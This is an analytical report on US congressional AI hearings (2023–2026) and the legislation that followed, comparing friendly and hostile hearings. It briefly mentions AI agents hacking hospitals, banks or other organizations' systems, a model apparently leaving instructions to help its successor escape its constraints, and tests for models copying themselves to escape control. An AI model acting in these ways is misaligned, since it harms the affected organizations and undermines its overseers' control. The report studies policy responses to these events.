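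Larger counts of witnesses will need better records. POPVOX's searchable *Senate Witness Explorer* takes witnesses' names and job titles from the tables of contents of official hearing records. It lists the four executives who testified in May 2025, but a researcher would still have to sort them by type. The method also depends on records that appear late. The House Judiciary Committee did not publish *AI at a Crossroads*, the official transcript of its September 2025 hearing, until 2026.

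### Altman asks for a license, 2023

Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* quotes a Washington Post reporter who found Altman's first hearing "much less combative" than the first hearings of the heads of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter. The goodwill began before the hearing, as Altman had reportedly spoken to about 60 lawmakers at a private dinner the previous night. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do".

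Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to Hendrix, Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
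3. Outside experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy then asked, half in jest, whether Altman would be qualified to run such a system, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Members rarely suggest that a witness regulate his own industry.

The third witness, Gary Marcus, asked for something similar, a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Only Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted less regulation, calling for "precision regulation", which would set rules for risky uses of AI but not for the technology itself. She also doubted that a new agency was needed.

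Montgomery also got the roughest questioning. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, cut off her explanation with "Nope, nope, nope" and could not see how anyone could oppose an agency for such a transformative technology. Graham told Altman, who wanted the agency, that he was on the right track. Both witnesses represented large companies and Graham questioned them minutes apart, but only Altman agreed with him about the agency.

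At the hearing, Marsha Blackburn also pressed Altman on whether OpenAI had used Garth Brooks's songs without permission, and Jon Ossoff warned that senators would look "very harshly" on products that harmed children. But Marcus, a fellow witness, had to point out that Altman had not answered Blumenthal's question about his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

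In his opening statement, before any witness spoke, Blumenthal called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and accept liability for harm. He didn't mention licensing. Of the ideas that senators later took up, licensing is therefore the one that testimony is most likely to have influenced, although Altman could have raised it in the private meetings.

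In July, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and called for mandatory testing of new models. The other witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also wanted regulation. The subcommittee's first two hearings on AI were friendly in tone, and most of the witnesses favored binding rules.

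### Altman warns against rules, 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on competition with China, alongside the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft. Cruz had set the direction before any witness spoke. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) quotes him as hoping to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain". In his opening statement, he announced a forthcoming bill to loosen rules for AI companies.

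*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Senators from both parties were friendly. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, spoke of a proud moment for the Pacific Northwest and said, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best." Brian Schatz, another Democrat, gave Altman and Microsoft's president 15 seconds each "for some cheerleading" about how AI could improve government services.

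Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. Schatz then said that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval in advance. In 2023, Altman had proposed that a federal agency license advanced models before release, and senators of both parties on a different committee had spoken warmly of licensing.

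When Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no. He added that "some policy is good" but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. But he was the only one of the four witnesses who saw no need for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set AI standards, though he said it could help.

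On the four-part scale, a license scores 3 points for duties, and voluntary standards that the industry writes score 0. Klobuchar's approach might score 2, depending on the text. Altman's 2025 position was vague enough to fit either voluntary standards or Klobuchar's approach, but it clearly ruled out the license he had asked for in 2023.

Cruz, the chair, also criticized the industry, complaining that many companies had "foolishly" supported testing rules and government guidance. Graham had earlier scolded IBM for wanting too little regulation. In both cases, how the senator treated companies depended on his own view of regulation.

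The four executives on the friendly panel also left a mistake by Cruz uncorrected when they answered his question. He said that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. PBS reported that the executives "unanimously" urged Congress to streamline policy, which suggests that all of them were there to argue against such rules. A consumer advocate or a California legislator would have had a reason to correct Cruz.

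### Why the request changed

Several explanations fit Altman's change of position. The Republican majority elected in 2024 was less interested in regulation, and a company that wants help with power plants and permits has reason to agree with the people who can give it. Axios (2025) reported that the four companies wanted minimal regulation and maximum government support. ChatGPT had also grown to more than 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI had more to lose from a delay.

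A licensing requirement may also have become a greater burden for OpenAI. In 2023 Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for far more powerful future systems, so OpenAI could ask for licensing without needing a license for its current products. Two years later, its next models were probably closer to any licensing threshold. Altman himself explained the change by saying he had learned more about how the world works.

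The change was partly one of emphasis, because Altman had already warned about China in 2023. When Peter Welch of Vermont asked him that year about the dangers of a new agency, he first answered that it might slow American companies down and let China move ahead. By 2025, that caution had become the main argument.

OpenAI's position shifted again in September 2026, when the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee. But Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify that month at a hearing on AI agents that had hacked other organizations' systems. OpenAI said it had received the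 invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

The four possible combinations of tone and request have all occurred, although one of them only within a single exchange.

| | Friendly treatment | Hostile treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks for binding rules | OpenAI, May 2023 | OpenAI, September 2026, with Altman absent |
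| Company asks for light rules | OpenAI, May 2025 | IBM, questioned by Graham in May 2023 |

Tone and the policy a company asks for are separate variables, and a dataset needs a column for each. Altman's first two hearings would score about the same on tone, but he asked for a license in the first and called prior approval disastrous in the second. Comparing the same witness rules out differences between witnesses as an explanation, but the committee, the majority party and the subject also changed, so the comparison can't show why he changed his request.

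A hearing's tone and the strength of legislation may still be related. Members are friendlier to witnesses who agree with them, so a friendly hearing suggests that the company and the committee want similar rules, which could be strict or light.

### Warnings about regulatory capture

Some people distrusted Altman's 2023 proposal from the start. When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture. He said an agency might only appear to act while imposing burdens that "only the big players" could bear. Altman had just said that a rule OpenAI could handle might be too much for a smaller company. Blumenthal agreed that rules can help large companies grow and shut out competitors. He added that companies would run "circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

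The harshest criticism came from a competitor, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through their lobbying. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta let others download its models and a licensing system might have restricted that. His accusation could still be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same warning from Marcus, who also wanted an agency.

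OpenAI's later position counts somewhat against the accusation. If the company had wanted a license mainly to keep out rivals, it should have wanted one more as rivals multiplied, yet by 2025 Altman opposed requiring approval in advance. But a license may have come to threaten OpenAI as much as its competitors, or the 2023 request may have carried little risk because Congress was unlikely to act on it.

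The 2025 requests fit Stigler's theory in a different way. Critics in 2023 suspected the industry of wanting to keep out rivals, while the executives in 2025 asked for something closer to a subsidy, including public investment in skills, more electricity, faster permits and help with exports. Startups could share some of these benefits, but companies that build enormous data centers gain the most.

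### Critics in the witness chair

The hearings with the fewest industry witnesses were the harshest on the companies. In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Unlike most outside critics, they could describe how the companies made decisions about safety.

Different witnesses can change the tone of a discussion even if the subject is the same. In May 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, congratulated Altman on becoming a father and asked how they could work together to protect children. Altman agreed that he wouldn't want his child's best friend to be an AI bot, and said people increasingly relied on AI for emotional support. Moreno thanked him and praised his team.

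Four months later, Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents on the same subject. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son Sewell died at 14 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A second mother testified anonymously, and experts from the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association also testified. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced a plan to estimate users' ages and restrict what its chatbot would discuss with teenagers. Meta had made a similar announcement shortly before its January 2024 hearing.

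The change in tone between the May hearing and the parents' testimony partly reflects new events, since Raine's family sued OpenAI in August. But a committee could have invited Garcia in May, because she had sued Character.AI the previous year.

Hawley's hearing of September 30, 2026, went further and addressed who should pay when an AI agent hacks a hospital or a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had announced a bill on the subject the day before. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended mandatory testing during development, even for systems that companies use only internally. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, wanted strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

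The other Republicans took a different approach from the chair. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, and Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats called for mandatory standards. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that companies' voluntary promises would be "empty declarations". A day earlier at the White House, AI executives had signed a set of such promises, which President Trump called "morally binding".

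The witnesses at Hawley's hearing were one-sided, since none spoke for an AI developer. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, also describes a panel of researchers, legal scholars and security experts. But not all senators in Hawley's own party agreed with the witnesses he chose.

### Panels without companies that companies would like

The opposite problem arises when witnesses who side with industry work outside it. At the House Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on preemption in September 2025, the Republicans' witnesses were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center. *AI Hearings* (2025), by Akin Gump, a law firm that tracks AI policy, reports that all three argued that federal law should stop states from stifling innovation. None worked for an AI company, so a count by affiliation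 would find no industry influence among them, even though large developers wanted much the same policy.

The chair, Darrell Issa, described the hearing as "perhaps the last" before a markup, so the committee was already planning to legislate. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee heard testimony on AI regulation on May 21, 2025, a week after the full committee had approved a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws. As with the nuclear waste bill, these witnesses testified too late to affect the committee's text.

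Thierer also testified at that hearing, along with representatives of the US Chamber of Commerce and the investment firm General Catalyst, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. For the June 2026 hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists Sarah Myers West, who led AI Now with Kak, alongside witnesses from a technology trade association and two think tanks. Under a strict definition, a hearing with one critic on a panel of four is not one-sided, but that critic has to answer three other witnesses.

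Think tanks don't always side with industry, though. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, one of the Banking Committee's witnesses, has supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Nvidia has opposed. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) notes that the committee oversees export controls. Feith's testimony could suit an AI developer that wants to stay ahead of Chinese rivals but hurt its chip supplier, so anyone coding a witness as "pro-industry" needs to specify which part of the industry they mean.

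### The hearings of 2026 on AI's benefits

Many hearings in 2026 have dealt with what AI can do for the economy, and these seldom attract much attention. Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026) describes a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing in March, titled "Less Hype, More Help", whose witnesses included executives from Siemens and from Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists. Companies that sell such applications may have little in common with those that build the most powerful models. On December 1, the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) was on "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives", a title that implies the benefits are already established.

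Data centers have divided members more. In February a House Science subcommittee heard from Google, a free-market think tank and a university about data center permits, according to Hill Heat's *Assessing Policy Options to Increase Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). In April a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held one of the few AI-related hearings on specific bills. Hill Heat's *AI and the Grid* (2026) lists seven bills, including the Ratepayer Protection Act and a bill to protect families from data centers' energy costs. Republicans chaired both hearings, but the second was about costs that AI companies may impose on members' own voters.

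Hearings on AI's dangers can also include friendly moments. In December 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee examined whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The committee's press release, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), quotes the chair, John Joyce, on AI's "extraordinary promise" for patients and the need to check whether safeguards were adequate, and Dan Crenshaw asking, "What about the good parts?" The committee's majority chose those excerpts, so a researcher who coded tone from press releases would be measuring how the majority presented the hearings.

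Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Republicans and Democrats clashed over state AI rules. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, objected to the idea that the Federal Communications Commission could override state laws on its own. He directed his anger at the agency's chairman, not at AI companies.

### Meetings without a transcript

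The most influential conversations may have taken place outside hearings, in the closed "AI Insight Forums" that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organized for senators in 2023. The first, in September, brought Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk together with labor and civil rights leaders. Hawley called it a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had objected in writing that June, before the forums began. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the private format a consequential mistake and urge the Democratic majority that takes over the Senate in January 2027 not to repeat it. Hickok had testified at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing in March 2023, two months before Altman, and said that the country lacked the necessary laws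 and expertise. Researchers can compare that public testimony with what Congress did next, but for the forums they have only guest lists, written statements and participants' recollections.

Members of Congress who want a public hearing can't always get one. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether one of its models had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange that, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. The minority can call its own witnesses only once the majority has scheduled a hearing. A list of hearings therefore leaves out the hostile ones that a majority declined to hold, which makes Congress look friendlier to an industry than its members are.

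## What AI legislation followed the hearings

As of early December 2026, none of the ten hearings had led to a federal law. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills since 2023, but the main one to become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, followed a little-noticed hearing in Dallas. A comparison of friendly and hostile hearings must therefore rely mostly on what members proposed afterward and how far each proposal got.

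The table scores the main proposals as if Congress had enacted them. The last two scores are provisional because they rely on press accounts of the terms and assume large fines.

| Proposal | Coverage | Duties | Enforcement | Preemption | Total (of 12) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, September 2023 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11: strong | Never became a bill |
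| TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10: strong | Law |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1: weak | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Cruz's SANDBOX Act, September 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3: weak | No law |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8: strong | No law |
| GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12: strong | Replaced in committee |
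| GUARD Act, as the committee approved it in April 2026 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11: strong | No law |
| Senate Commerce draft, September 2026 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7: weak | Under negotiation that month |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8: strong | Cruz blocked a quick vote |

### From Altman's license to a framework

Josh Hawley, then the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023, circulated five principles for AI legislation three weeks later, according to Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023). One was to require licenses for building generative AI. Hawley had been skeptical at the hearing, saying that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them and asking why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. A week after releasing the principles, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the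 protection of Section 230. Ted Cruz blocked it that December when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent.

The two senators released a broader outline in early September. The text, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains versions of all three rules that Altman had proposed. An independent body would license developers, who would have to test their models before release and submit to audits. The senators also went further than Altman in several ways:

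- Altman wanted licenses for much more powerful future systems, but the framework names GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.
- People harmed by AI could sue the companies.
- The oversight body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture, the danger that both Hawley and Gary Marcus had raised in May.

This is the strongest evidence from the AI hearings for the information route. Altman's request came first, a skeptical senator then adopted it, and the text addresses an objection raised at the same hearing. But Altman wasn't the only source. The director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, had told the House Science Committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software, according to a CSET commentary. Marcus had also asked for an agency.

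The framework is also evidence against the suspicion that friendly hearings produce weak proposals. The senators treated Altman warmly and adopted a stricter version of his suggestion. Microsoft and Nvidia testified several days after the framework's release, so their testimony could not have shaped it.

No law followed. At that hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" (Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (Inside Privacy, 2023) reported that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. Democrats controlled the Senate for another year after that deadline, but the licensing bill never appeared.

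### A more alarmed bill with weaker rules

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. By then, the subcommittee that heard Altman had also heard former insiders accuse AI companies of neglecting safety. Hawley now chaired a different Judiciary subcommittee, which had heard from bereaved parents earlier that month. The bill, whose language is more dramatic than the framework's, would have the Energy Department study whether AI could escape human control and develop options for preventing "artificial superintelligence," including nationalization.

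The requirements are lighter, however. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in a federal testing program and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Companies could not release such a model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

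But a developer would not have to pass the tests. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, which could release the model anyway. That is why the bill scores 2 for duties and a license requirement scores 3. The department also couldn't change the computing threshold unless Congress approved the change by resolution, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power might fall outside the rules for years. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

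The same two senators proposed a strict law after friendly hearings and a milder one after a hostile hearing. The change of administration is a more likely reason than the change in tone. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted the bill with President Trump's move away from the previous administration's focus on safety. A bill that only gathers evidence is easier for a Republican to sponsor. The department would still have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, within 360 days.

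The former insiders' hearing is more clearly linked to another bill, which would give workers at AI companies who report dangers the protections that witnesses had asked for. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the full Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025, with Blumenthal and Hawley among the cosponsors. The bill would restrict how companies treat their staff rather than how they build AI, so it doesn't fit the scale well.

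### The law that passed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also gives websites 48 hours to remove such an image after a victim reports it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. About a week later Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing in Dallas. The witnesses included a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The hearing counts as hostile because most of the witnesses were victims or their advocates, but it came too late to explain why Cruz wrote the bill. The girl's case is a better explanation, since her family had already brought it to his office.

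The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024 and again in February 2025. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and the president signed it on May 19. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta, Google and Snap endorsed it. Digital rights groups objected that people could use false reports to get lawful material taken down.

The law resembles FOSTA, the 2018 sex trafficking law, in having sympathetic victims, a narrow target and companies willing to accept it. It scores 10 points, but it mostly binds social media platforms and other websites, and it puts no new duties on the makers of AI models. Scored strictly as a law on AI developers, it would get 0 for coverage and 7 in total, which is weak.

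In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a related bill that would require platforms to remove AI-generated likenesses the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### The fight over state laws

Congress's largest vote on AI was about whether states could keep their own AI rules. On May 14, 2025, six days after Cruz's friendly hearing with Altman, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state AI laws. Republicans put it in a budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority. Because Senate rules require everything in such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue, Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition for receiving federal broadband funds.

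The proposed freeze on state AI rules would have been an extremely weak law, since it removed those rules and put nothing in their place. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and seventeen Republican governors later asked Senate leaders to drop the idea. Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted such laws and child safety rules. She then decided the exemptions were inadequate and moved to strike the freeze. The Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis opposed. The margin exaggerates how united senators were, because Cruz voted with the majority once he had clearly lost.

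The bill's failure was a defeat for large AI developers, as having no law would have been for cigarette makers in 1965. A study that counted every failed bill as a win for the industry would misclassify this one.

Supporters of preemption have tried again several times since.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it |
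| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | Most AI laws, for five years, with exceptions | None | Blackburn withdrew |
| November 2025 | Language for the annual defense bill | Enforcement of AI laws | Unsettled | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Laws on AI development, for three years | A federal framework | No law |
| September 2026 | Senate Commerce draft | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation that month |

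*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the November attempt. After the attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law on its own.

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that their draft would preempt only state laws on how companies develop AI, a limit that might score 2 for preemption. The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)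 reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The proposed period of preemption has shrunk from ten years to three. Supporters found that they couldn't get preemption without giving something in return, and they now offer federal rules. This looks like the reverse of the usual consent route, in which Congress wants a rule and gives the industry preemption to get it.

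### Waivers for AI companies

In his opening statement at the May 2025 hearing, Cruz announced a bill to loosen federal rules, which he introduced that September as the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder them, for two years at a time and up to ten years in all. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to reduce them.

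The SANDBOX Act gets 3 points only because it leaves state laws in place. The scale measures new requirements and has no score below zero for removing existing ones, so it understates the difference between the act and the licensing framework.

Of all the AI hearings, this one best fits the popular suspicion that friendly hearings lead to friendly bills. But Cruz described the bill before any witness spoke, so he can't have gotten the idea from the four executives that day, though he might have gotten it in earlier private meetings.

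### Parents' testimony and the GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after parents told his subcommittee about their children's deaths. The bill would ban AI companions, chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18.

Hawley later said that the bill in many ways began when Senator Katie Britt asked him, after a hearing on the subject, why Congress could never do anything to protect children, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), from Britt's office. Britt credited the parents' stories. These accounts may overstate the hearing's role, because senators have reason to thank grieving parents who are in the room, and both senators had already joined a letter to Meta about chatbots that held "sensual" conversations with children. The hearing seems to have turned an existing concern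 into a bill, as Frances Haugen's testimony did for the Kids Online Safety Act.

The Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill before approving it on April 30, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints both versions.

| Provision | As introduced | As approved | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Users of all general chatbots | Users of AI companions only | Weaker |
| Reminder that the chatbot isn't human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start only | Weaker |
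| Crime of encouraging suicide | Covers users of any age | Covers minors only | Weaker |
| Attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and broad rulemaking | No subpoena clause, and narrower rulemaking | Weaker |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation | Stronger |
| Equally protective state laws | Kept | Kept | None |

Four of the six provisions became weaker, but the total fell by only one point because the scale doesn't capture changes within a category. The new age-check rule applies to companion services, now defined as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship and respond to a user's emotional disclosures. Among the families who testified, Megan Garcia's son used Character.AI, which clearly meets this definition. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, and a court might have to decide whether it does too.

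NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, told the committee that age checks would force AI companies to store sensitive personal data that criminals could steal, Roll Call reported. Limiting the checks to companions and allowing companies to rely on information from a bank or app store partly answers that complaint, although the public record doesn't show who asked for the changes. NetChoice still wanted the committee to reject the bill. Senator Josh Hawley said the industry had lobbied loudly at the last minute, but the committee approved the bill 22 to 0, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Parents watched from the audience, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

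Other senators have since written their own versions. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in June to protect children's safety and privacy when they use chatbots, Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported. In July Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed requiring parental safeguards and banning romantic exchanges between chatbots and minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved, along with the Kids Online Safety Act, a package that would make AI companies offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use, Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) reported. The number of bills shows that the subject is popular, but competing bills also give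 leaders a reason to wait.

### The rush of September 2026

In late summer 2026, incidents involving AI agents, followed by public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees, did more to revive stalled bills than any hearing had. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and pressed for a markup in September.

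Hawley and Blumenthal urged Senate leaders to hold a vote on their year-old testing bill, writing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu promoted a bill with a Republican colleague to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Solender noted that bipartisan cooperation in Congress now tends to come during crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022.

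The most important talks took place in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill within days. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the terms included a duty of care for AI companies, government power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the most supportive, and that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the bill would let the industry police itself.

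That draft gets 7 points and counts as weak because it preempts state law. If it left states free to go further, it would get 9 and count as strong, with a stricter duty than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains. The critics' fear about self-policing would also matter, because a power to block models does little if the companies do the testing.

On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at risk. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board too much power.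 He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that federal standards had to deal with state laws. He also said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune.

The same day, after a White House lunch with AI executives, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. In a voluntary commitment that Trump also signed, the executives said only that it might make sense to write the steps into law "over time". Warner's request may have been a way of taking a position, as such requests often are. If so, it was effective, because it made Cruz object in public.

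In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework on catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The annual defense bill is the last chance for AI provisions in this Congress. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for limits on the Pentagon's use of AI in the final text. Congress had not yet voted on that text in early December, so no such limits were law. They would bind the military more than the AI companies, so they would add little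 to the coverage score.

### Friendly and hostile hearings compared

Adding the Dallas hearing to the ten in the earlier table gives eleven.

| Tone | Hearings | No law | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Split | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the four hostile hearings led to a law, and none of the friendly ones did. But even if tone made no difference, there would be a 4 in 11 chance, or 36 percent, that the only law came from a hostile hearing.

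The result also depends on how one classifies the Dallas hearing. Meta, Google and Snap later endorsed the bill that the victims supported, so a researcher who compared the witnesses' position with the companies' eventual one could reasonably call the hearing friendly. The friendly group would then have one law from seven hearings and the hostile group none from three, which would reverse the conclusion.

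Proposals that followed hostile hearings seem to be twice as strong, on average, as those that followed friendly ones. Cruz's SANDBOX Act (3 points) and his version of the state-law freeze (1 point) followed the friendly hearing of May 2025, and the licensing framework (11) followed the friendly hearings of 2023. These three average 5 points. The testing bill (8) and the GUARD Act as introduced (12) followed hostile hearings and average 10.

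This comparison is fragile too. The framework followed two hearings, and two of the three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were professors warning about AI. Classifying that hearing as hostile because of its witnesses, and linking the framework to it, would give averages of 2 for friendly hearings and 10.3 for hostile ones, widening the gap from 5 points to 8.3. Excluding the framework because it was never a bill would leave a gap of 8.

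The links between hearings and bills are also partly guesswork. The testing bill came a year after the former insiders' hearing but only thirteen days after the parents' hearing, which was about a different subject. Three proposals already existed when the relevant hearing began. Cruz had announced the SANDBOX Act, he and Klobuchar had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Hawley had announced his plan to make companies liable for rogue AI agents a day before the September 2026 hearing.

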